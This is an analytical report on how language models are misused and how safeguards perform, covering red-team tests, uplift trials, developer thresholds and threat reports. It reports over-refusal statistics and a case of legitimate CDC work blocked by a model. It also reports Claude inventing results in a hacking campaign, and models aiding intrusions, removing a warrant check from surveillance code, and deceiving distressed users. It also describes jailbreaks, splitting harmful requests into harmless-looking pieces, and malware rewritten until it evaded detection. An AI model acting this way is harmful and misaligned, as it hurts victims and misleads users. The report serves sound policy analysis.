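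To support this, OpenAI tried the requests behind 325 earlier responses on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. By OpenAI's count, three of the original responses fell short of its policies. FedScoop reports that the newer model refused the prompts behind those three.

GAO says it got what it was after from three responses out of 325, a rate below 1% that would look like a strong result for the safeguards in a table of attack success rates. Walsh described discussing more than 300 prompts with one company, probably OpenAI. He said its representatives counted about a third of the answers as benign, a third as refusals and much of the rest as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. He replied that the safeguards had still failed, because the investigators had obtained the harmful information.

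A company that grades answers one at a time may correctly find almost all of them acceptable, even if an investigator can combine those with the few bad ones to form a plan. The number of bad answers is therefore a poor guide to how much more capable they make an attacker. Three bad answers could contain everything that was hard to find, or only what a search engine would have supplied.

The replay is also weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. GAO's investigators wrote each prompt in response to what the older model had just told them. If GPT-6 Astra had refused, they would have reworded the request, but a replay only reuses the original prompts. Developers may also have trained the newer model on similar attacks, in which case it would resist those exact wordings better than new ones. OpenAI chose which responses counted as failures, and nobody outside the company has published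 a repeat of the test. A fair test would give a new team the same 12 hours with the newer model.

### Tests that count harmful answers

GAO's investigators worked hard to get their answers. *Killer Apps* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, reports 720 responses that testers collected from ten popular chatbots while posing as teenagers interested in violence. Eight chatbots usually gave help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not.

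This sample is much larger than GAO's and uses similar conversations with every product, so it is better evidence about differences between chatbots. It also shows a different failure from an expert jailbreak, because many chatbots' safeguards apparently failed under very little pressure. One firm refusal might deter a teenager in a violent mood, so these failures could matter even if the answers contained nothing new.

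The 720 responses do not measure uplift, though. A developer should worry when its chatbot names a public building or describes a common type of weapon, but the teenager could have found the same information on a map or a shop's website. To measure uplift, the testers would have needed a second group with a search engine, and a way to judge whether the chatbot group was better prepared.

Cisco has also tested models with biology questions over several turns of conversation. A good answer could matter more in biology, because beginners have less access to the necessary skills. But such tests can show only whether a model that first refuses will answer if the user persists. A correct answer about laboratory work does not show that the person who asked could do the work.

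### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The most direct evidence about practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a trial in which beginners did real laboratory work. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner can use a model's help in the laboratory. A beginner may not know what to ask, may fail to draw out what the model knows, or may be unable to follow good advice over weeks of work. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they had ten or fewer participants, lasted only a short time, or both.

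Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to two groups, one that could use LLMs and one that had the internet without them. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be more able or more motivated than people who do not, and in a simple comparison of users with non-users, that difference would look like an effect of the chatbot.

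To avoid fooling themselves, they also registered the design in advance, fixed the statistical plan before learning which participants were in which group, and had independent judges decide who had succeeded. Without such rules, researchers can try several analyses and report the most striking one.

Four of the 77 people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the LLM group and one fewer in the internet group would have reversed the order, so the result gives no reason to think that the models made people worse at the task.

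The trial also does not show that the models had no effect. A standard calculation from its counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the internet group's, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by four fifths or nearly tripling it. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the LLM group's true success rate were at least about 22%, more than three times that of the internet group. The trial is therefore evidence against an enormous effect on completing the workflow, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

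The individual tasks are more informative, because more people completed them. The LLM group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. People with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps of a task, even when they did not finish it.

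After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The range includes no effect (a ratio of 1) and a modest reduction in success, but excludes a fivefold improvement.

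Because the researchers chose this analysis afterwards, it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It is still the best single estimate the trial offers, and a ratio of 1.4 may matter more than it appears to. If a project needed three such tasks in a row, and the improvements were independent, the ratio for the whole would be

$$1.4^3\approx 2.7$$

This is just inside the interval for the main outcome, so the trial cannot rule it out. The trial also provides no direct evidence for it, since slightly fewer people in the LLM group finished the workflow.

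These results may apply only partly to a real attacker. The participants were novices, so the trial shows little about what a trained biologist would gain, who needs less basic coaching but can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A real attacker could also spend longer, work with others or hire help. But the participants had a working laboratory and its supplies. An attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention, and a chatbot's advice might help less with that.

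The trial's most obvious limit is that its models date from mid-2025, and their successors are considerably more capable. Newer models might explain a failed experiment more accurately or interpret a photograph of it, and people now have more practice using models. But better answers may change little if the main obstacle is manual skill or the patience to repeat a failed step. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026, so nobody knows which of these factors matters more.

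*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect for computer-based work. On problems that required no laboratory, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information despite safeguards.

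The two studies are reasonably consistent. Models help beginners a great deal with written problems but, at least in 2025, much less with laboratory work. GAO's plans were also written answers, and its experts judged them viable. But the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong in carrying out a sound plan, even for people who have weeks to try and no need to hide their work.

The gap between getting help and carrying out an attack may be narrower for other kinds of attack. Fraud and much of hacking take place entirely on a computer, where an agent can do the work itself and the attacker's lack of skill hardly matters. A finding of little uplift in a biology laboratory therefore doesn't show that the risk from these attacks is low.

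### How developers set capability thresholds

The leading developers define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. They cannot wait for a trial that takes months before releasing a model, so they use written tests, expert red-teaming and small uplift studies to judge whether it has reached a threshold. They usually test a version with its safeguards removed, to learn what an attacker would gain if every safeguard failed.

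The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

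The framework compares the help a model gives in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a competitor's is just as dangerous. But a High rating does not by itself show that the model adds anything to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

Anthropic sets a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In an Anthropic study for the 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold and released it with stronger protections, including the constitutional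 classifiers.

The 2.5 is a ratio of marks for a written plan. It would equal the ratio of successful attacks only if every mark were worth the same in practice, and the laboratory trial gives good reason to doubt that. A plan with 63% of the marks may still fail because one step is wrong, and a plan with 90% may fail if the person following it has never worked in a laboratory.

The latest determinations differ by subject.

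| Developer | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, as a precaution, from ChatGPT agent in July 2025 | High, as a precaution, for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026; Critical for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Threshold for novel weapons not reached by Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 | No formal threshold in its policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 |

OpenAI's cyber rating for its models went from High to Critical in about seven months. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model rated Critical. OpenAI limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so for most users the rating describes what the model could do if somebody broke its safeguards.

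Anthropic's judgement of Claude Mythos 5 was a closer call. Its June 2026 system card states that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concludes that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true if the help falls short of what the threshold requires, but a reader who saw only the conclusion might suppose that the model gave such actors little help.

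Many of these ratings are precautionary, given because the company could not rule the ability out. Critics who cite such a rating as proof that the model makes attackers more capable are mistaken.

Each developer writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, even though it stands to earn money from the release. Outside testers can supply some evidence but don't make the decision. Vague terms in a threshold, such as "meaningful" or "significantly", let the developer interpret results in its own favor, and it can also rewrite the threshold.

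Thresholds also reserve the strongest protection for the largest harms. OpenAI's framework concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither of GAO's scenarios falls clearly within the framework's categories for biology, chemistry or cyber, so a model could pass every threshold test and still help with attacks like those GAO examined. Protection against such attacks comes mostly from ordinary refusal training and monitoring, together with defences unrelated to AI. Homeland Security News Wire calls the chatbot's refusal a weak first lock and argues that its failure matters more because most of the defences behind it are unfinished.

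## What malicious users have done with language models

Much of the public record of how people have tried to misuse language models comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about accounts they have banned and what the users were doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common.

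### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days its investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Anthropic published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

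The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, without giving an exact number.

The operators chose each target and entered it into software they had built around Claude. The software divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once a human had approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It kept detailed notes so that an operator could resume the work after a break or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.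 Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

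In these two examples, humans account for about 3% to 5% of the time, less than the 10% to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Setting up each attack may account for the difference. But Anthropic does not say whether its figure is a share of hours, requests or tasks, or whether it includes the weeks or months spent building the software. A share of the labour is also a poor measure of who contributed most, because choosing the right target may matter more than a thousand automated scans.

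Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. Some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of the discoveries it presented as important were public information. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This checking took time, so the attackers saved less labour than the 80% to 90% figure implies.

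Security researchers outside the company soon questioned the account, mainly because they could not check it. Anthropic named no victims and did not set out its evidence for blaming China. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that help other defenders recognise the same attackers. Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's autonomy, since hackers have long used software to automate much of this work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

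Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, because it makes Claude look powerful and the report recommends using AI for defence. But the company also admitted that its safeguards failed long enough for the campaign to start, and it described mistakes that make Claude look less impressive. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign took place and that Claude did much of the routine work, but Claude's exact share of the work and the attackers' identity are harder to accept on the published evidence.

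### Other computer intrusions

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use of AI among them was making offensive tools such as malware, which 67.3% had done, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Some of these users needed little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who used AI to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sold it.

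In most of the intrusions described in its 2026 report, Anthropic found that the model had carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just giving advice. One Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product stopped detecting it.

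There is more outside evidence for this case than for GTG-1002. Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods in July 2026, and Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting on a known Russian espionage group.

Criminals have caused damage on a similar scale. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to release it, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from another company. They also stole customers' access keys for AI models and used them to run further attacks. The keys' owners were charged for the computing and appeared to be responsible, which makes it harder for a provider to find the attacker by monitoring accounts.

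The attackers in the report used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, as hackers did before language models existed, and none of the intrusions depended on a wholly new technique. Anthropic argues that language models have instead reduced the labour required, so that one person can attack many organisations at once and profit from targets that were once not worth the trouble.

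### Fraud

Fraudsters use models for much the same office work as legitimate businesses. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes two cases from an OpenAI report published that February. In the first, a network aimed a fake dating service at men in Indonesia. It used ChatGPT to write advertising, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and draft internal reports that estimated the payout from each victim. Victims had to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions".

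The network claimed to earn thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI estimated that the scheme may have been defrauding hundreds of people a month, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026).

In the second case, the fraudsters posed as lawyers and American officials who could recover money lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT to write legal-sounding messages and forge credentials, including New York bar membership cards. Victims paid a fee in advance and got nothing back.

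In both schemes the model mostly helped people who were running the fraud themselves, but in a dating business that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026, Claude talked to the victims directly. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps that promised real people, but about three quarters of the profiles were Claude playing invented characters. Users had to buy credits to keep chatting. The company also hired real people for video calls so that suspicious users would believe the other profiles were real too.

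In two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented characters, who talked to at least 25,000 people. The company would have needed about 350 people to write that many, each working eight hours every day and writing one message a minute. Some users told the characters about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of these exchanges, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued to play the character. Anthropic does not estimate how much money the users lost.

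### Influence operations

Models have made propaganda cheaper to produce, but most recorded campaigns have struggled to find an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supporting different political sides in different places. Anthropic found little engagement from real readers and placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign has spread beyond the accounts that started it.

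An operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category because it had a radio station. A Russian-speaking organiser used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into daily scripts that appeared to be written by local journalists. Claude also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored staff on their articles. It refused a request to name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

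OpenAI has reported similar cases. One Russian-linked campaign wrote articles and comments in Spanish about an arrest in Argentina. Most of the Facebook pages it used had only a few hundred followers, but some regional news sites carried its articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists.

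The operators of the Russian campaign set up a fake research centre and hired local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT for other work, including creating fake leaked documents. Banning their accounts would therefore remove only part of the operation.

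The campaigns in these reports may have had small audiences partly because the companies intervened early. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its organisers are still preparing it, and disrupted several before they could build a following. It cannot follow the material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources to find out how many people saw it.

### Harassment and surveillance

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, after she criticised China over human rights. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help polishing status reports on the same campaign, Infobae reports. OpenAI linked the user to a much larger effort against China's critics that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff impersonated people, forged documents and filed false complaints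 about their targets' posts. They also used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so ChatGPT's refusal was unlikely to stop them.

With a language model, one person can now build harassment tools that once required a team. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then combined the stolen material with older leaks and published a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement. Anthropic banned the activist.

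Governments have used models to build systems to monitor their own citizens. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write most of a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the check for a court warrant from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. The finished platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

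Hate speech is not among the seven areas in Anthropic's 2026 report, although Chu and colleagues found that models will often translate or extend hateful text. One likely reason is that people can write abuse without help. Another is that a short insult gives investigators much less evidence than a long hacking campaign.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, users of Elon Musk's social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Many appeared publicly on X. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions one of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini.

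This misuse differs from help with a weapon or a hacking campaign because the model's output is itself the harm. The user does not need materials, skill or a further plan. The person in the image is harmed as soon as other people can see it, and deleting it later may not help much if others have saved it.

Users could apparently get Grok to produce sexualised images of people without a jailbreak. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still produced such images when the user said that the people depicted had not consented. X responded at the start of January by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. That put the responsibility on users, although X could also have stopped Grok from making the images.

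Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It is examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report that content, and how X decided what to remove. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026).

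Nine months later, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but not reached a finding. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed in its duties, it must first issue a provisional view and let the company respond. In the meantime, SpaceXAI stopped British users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content. X also closed a gap that had let users see pornography from accounts without an age check.

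Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it.

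The law also covers AI systems that are not advertised as tools for undressing people. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material, for example abuse detection. A general chatbot that can edit photographs therefore needs these safeguards too. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

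National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day, the European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge the ban, but it will be hard to enforce in countries with no regulator.

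### Weapons and planned violence

On 1 January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, an American soldier, died, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. The police said a few days later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing the attack. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. These accounts do not show that the chatbot's answers made the attack possible.

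In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. People can also ask such questions for legitimate reasons, so asking one is only weak evidence of a plot.

Anthropic has stronger evidence of misuse by organised weapons programmes. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket, and had more ambitious plans for missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that it could use without Claude.

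Anthropic also describes five biological cases in which scientists used its models. These are harder to interpret because the research could help either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one case, a classifier blocked a grant application for proposed work at a military institute on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator of the platform that the researchers used regained access within days. The platform also used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

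In another case, a researcher planned bird flu experiments using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic judges that these weaker models gave mostly clerical help. Both cases are real examples of the substitution that FAR.AI warned about. Safeguards on the best models reduced the help this researcher got, but the first group could look for a more permissive competitor.

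### Jailbreaks and ordinary requests

Several of the recorded cases apparently took no jailbreak.

| Case | What the user asked the model for | Did it take a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Hacking tasks | Yes |
| Yemeni rocket group | Guidance software, with its purpose hidden | For some requests |
| Indonesian dating scam | Advertising, translation and staff reports | Apparently not |
| Chinese dating apps | Conversation as an invented character | No |
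| Malian surveillance platform | Software engineering | Apparently not |
| Grok images | Sexualised images of real people | Apparently not |

In the Grok case, unlike the others that required no jailbreak, the harmful purpose was plain from the request, so a stricter model could have refused. The instructions for the dating apps looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to people who did not exist.

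Some cases fall in between because the user divided a harmful project into parts. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but it did less well when the developer asked for the same kind of work in harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic had similar difficulty with a Russian buyer of military goods, whose requests for price quotes and supplier lists all looked mundane.

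### How far to trust the record

The number of published cases depends on how much misuse occurs and on what providers notice and choose to report. If there are $N$ harmful operations on a company's service, it detects a share $d$ of them, and it publishes a share $q$ of those it detects, the expected number of published cases is

$$R=N\,d\,q$$

Twenty published cases could mean that there were 40 operations, of which the company caught half and reported all of those, or that there were 20,000, of which it caught 1% and reported a tenth of those. A longer report than last year's may therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or a different choice of cases. Nobody outside the company knows the share of operations it catches, $d$, or the share of those it reports, $q$, and the company can only estimate $d$.

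Careful users are also probably underrepresented among known cases because they are harder to detect. One of the suspected ShinyHunters members was easier to trace because he exposed his own server address and the access codes for his messaging accounts. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated.

Companies have reasons to publish some cases and leave out others. A report can show that a provider is vigilant or that its models are powerful, but it can also embarrass the provider. Anthropic's 2026 report accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models. The accusation may be correct, but Anthropic competes with these companies. The National (2026) quotes a social media user's complaint that the press repeats Anthropic's claims although nobody can verify them. The 2026 report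 is easier to verify than the GTG-1002 account because Anthropic published technical traces for several of the operations. But outsiders cannot check the biological cases, because Anthropic did not name the institutions, the countries or most of the organisms, in order to protect the scientists.

Despite these limits, the reports give a rough idea of which kinds of misuse are common and which are rare. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe people using models to write, translate, code and manage staff for schemes that would be familiar without AI. Intrusions that a model largely carries out appear less often, and mostly in the more recent reports. Evidence of biological misuse is rarer still. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

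Research demonstrations cannot fill the gaps. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of studies in which models wrote fake news, simulated commenters or planted false evidence for fact-checkers to find. These studies show only what a propagandist could do. The influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic found had plenty of text but usually lacked readers, which an experiment on writing fake news does not need. GAO's attack plans are also demonstrations, because its investigators never meant to carry them out.

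The largest gap in the evidence is still the private use of open-weight models. Providers have seen parts of it only when the same people also used a commercial service. OpenAI learned that the campaign against China's critics used DeepSeek and Qwen, and Anthropic found a Chinese weapons researcher running a private model alongside Claude.

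## What stronger safeguards cost legitimate users

Malicious requests appear to be a tiny share of what people ask language models, so most of the people a filter stops are honest, even if the filter is very accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 9 or 10 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so roughly one in 500 flagged requests is malicious.

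More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are malicious, $s$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags. Then

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, honest requests far outnumber malicious ones in the denominator. A better catch rate hardly helps, because a filter that caught all 10 malicious requests would still be right only once in about 500 flags. Reducing $f$ helps much more. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's final classifier system refused ordinary traffic in the 2026 study, the filter would stop about 500 honest requests, and one flag in 54 would be right.

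The result also depends on who uses the service. Imagine one for virologists that gets 10,000 requests, 100 of them malicious.

| Service | Malicious requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, 0.5% of honest requests flagged | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Virology service, 0.5% flagged | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| Virology service, 10% flagged | 95 | 990 | 9% |

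With the same filter, about two in three flags would now be correct. But honest virologists ask about the same organisms and methods as an attacker would, so the filter would probably make more mistakes in virology. The last row shows how quickly those mistakes could cancel the advantage of a narrow domain.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If the company running the general chatbot closed an account after every flag, it could lose nearly 5,000 innocent customers to catch ten malicious ones. It could instead send flagged requests to a second filter. If that filter were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 9 malicious requests and 25 legitimate ones would still be flagged, so about one in four of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the two filters would tend to misclassify the same requests, so the improvement would be smaller.

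### Over-refusal and the FORTRESS benchmark

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process may be refused because of the word "kill". *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

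Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the FORTRESS benchmark to measure both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Fortress* reports that experienced red-teamers wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it.

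Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the tested model's response contains particular harmful details. Three other language models vote on each question. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a "yes", and the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses. Lower is better for both. The scores below come from Scale AI's table of September 2025.

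| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with thinking | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Only the first and last rows suggest a straightforward trade-off between safety and usefulness. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, but their risk scores were 37 points apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than o1 on both measures. Developers can reduce both kinds of error by building a better filter or training the model better, while moving a filter's threshold only trades one for the other. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* calls the balancing act "structural, not solvable", which looks too pessimistic on this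 evidence.

The best risk score had fallen to 5.78 by late October 2026, according to Scale Labs, the company's benchmark site, while DeepSeek R1's 74.39 was still the worst. A lower risk score alone doesn't prove progress, because a model that refused everything would score zero. Small differences also mean little, since the original paper, *FORTRESS* (2025), gives DeepSeek R1 a risk score of 78.05 rather than 74.39. The harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have refused a far smaller share of everyday requests than the 21% it refused in the test.

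Refusal rates differ even more between models in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. One version concerns an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the third a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. All three versions describe legitimate research. Across 19 models, the refusal rate ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

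A low refusal rate did not necessarily mean good judgement. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and put each to every model five times. All four Claude models refused every time, but three other models refused only once in 75 trials. To measure how well a model distinguished between the research tasks, they subtracted its refusal rate for the harmless versions from its rate for the most sensitive ones:

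$$J=P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{dual-use})-P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{benign})$$

Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. But a model's $J$ rises when it refuses sensitive research that Weidener and colleagues themselves describe as legitimate. A scientist developing an antidote to a toxin would count that refusal as a failure.

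Refusals are especially disruptive in automated research, where a model carries out a series of steps and one refusal can stop the process. If a model had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing each of ten independent steps, and any refusal stopped the project, only about 60% of projects would finish.

### Legitimate work that safeguards have blocked

Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This was probably the outbreak aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius, which *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) covered in May 2026. Neither Digital Trends nor The Next Web indicates that the block delayed the response, so the case shows that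 filters can interfere with public health work during an outbreak, but not that anyone was harmed.

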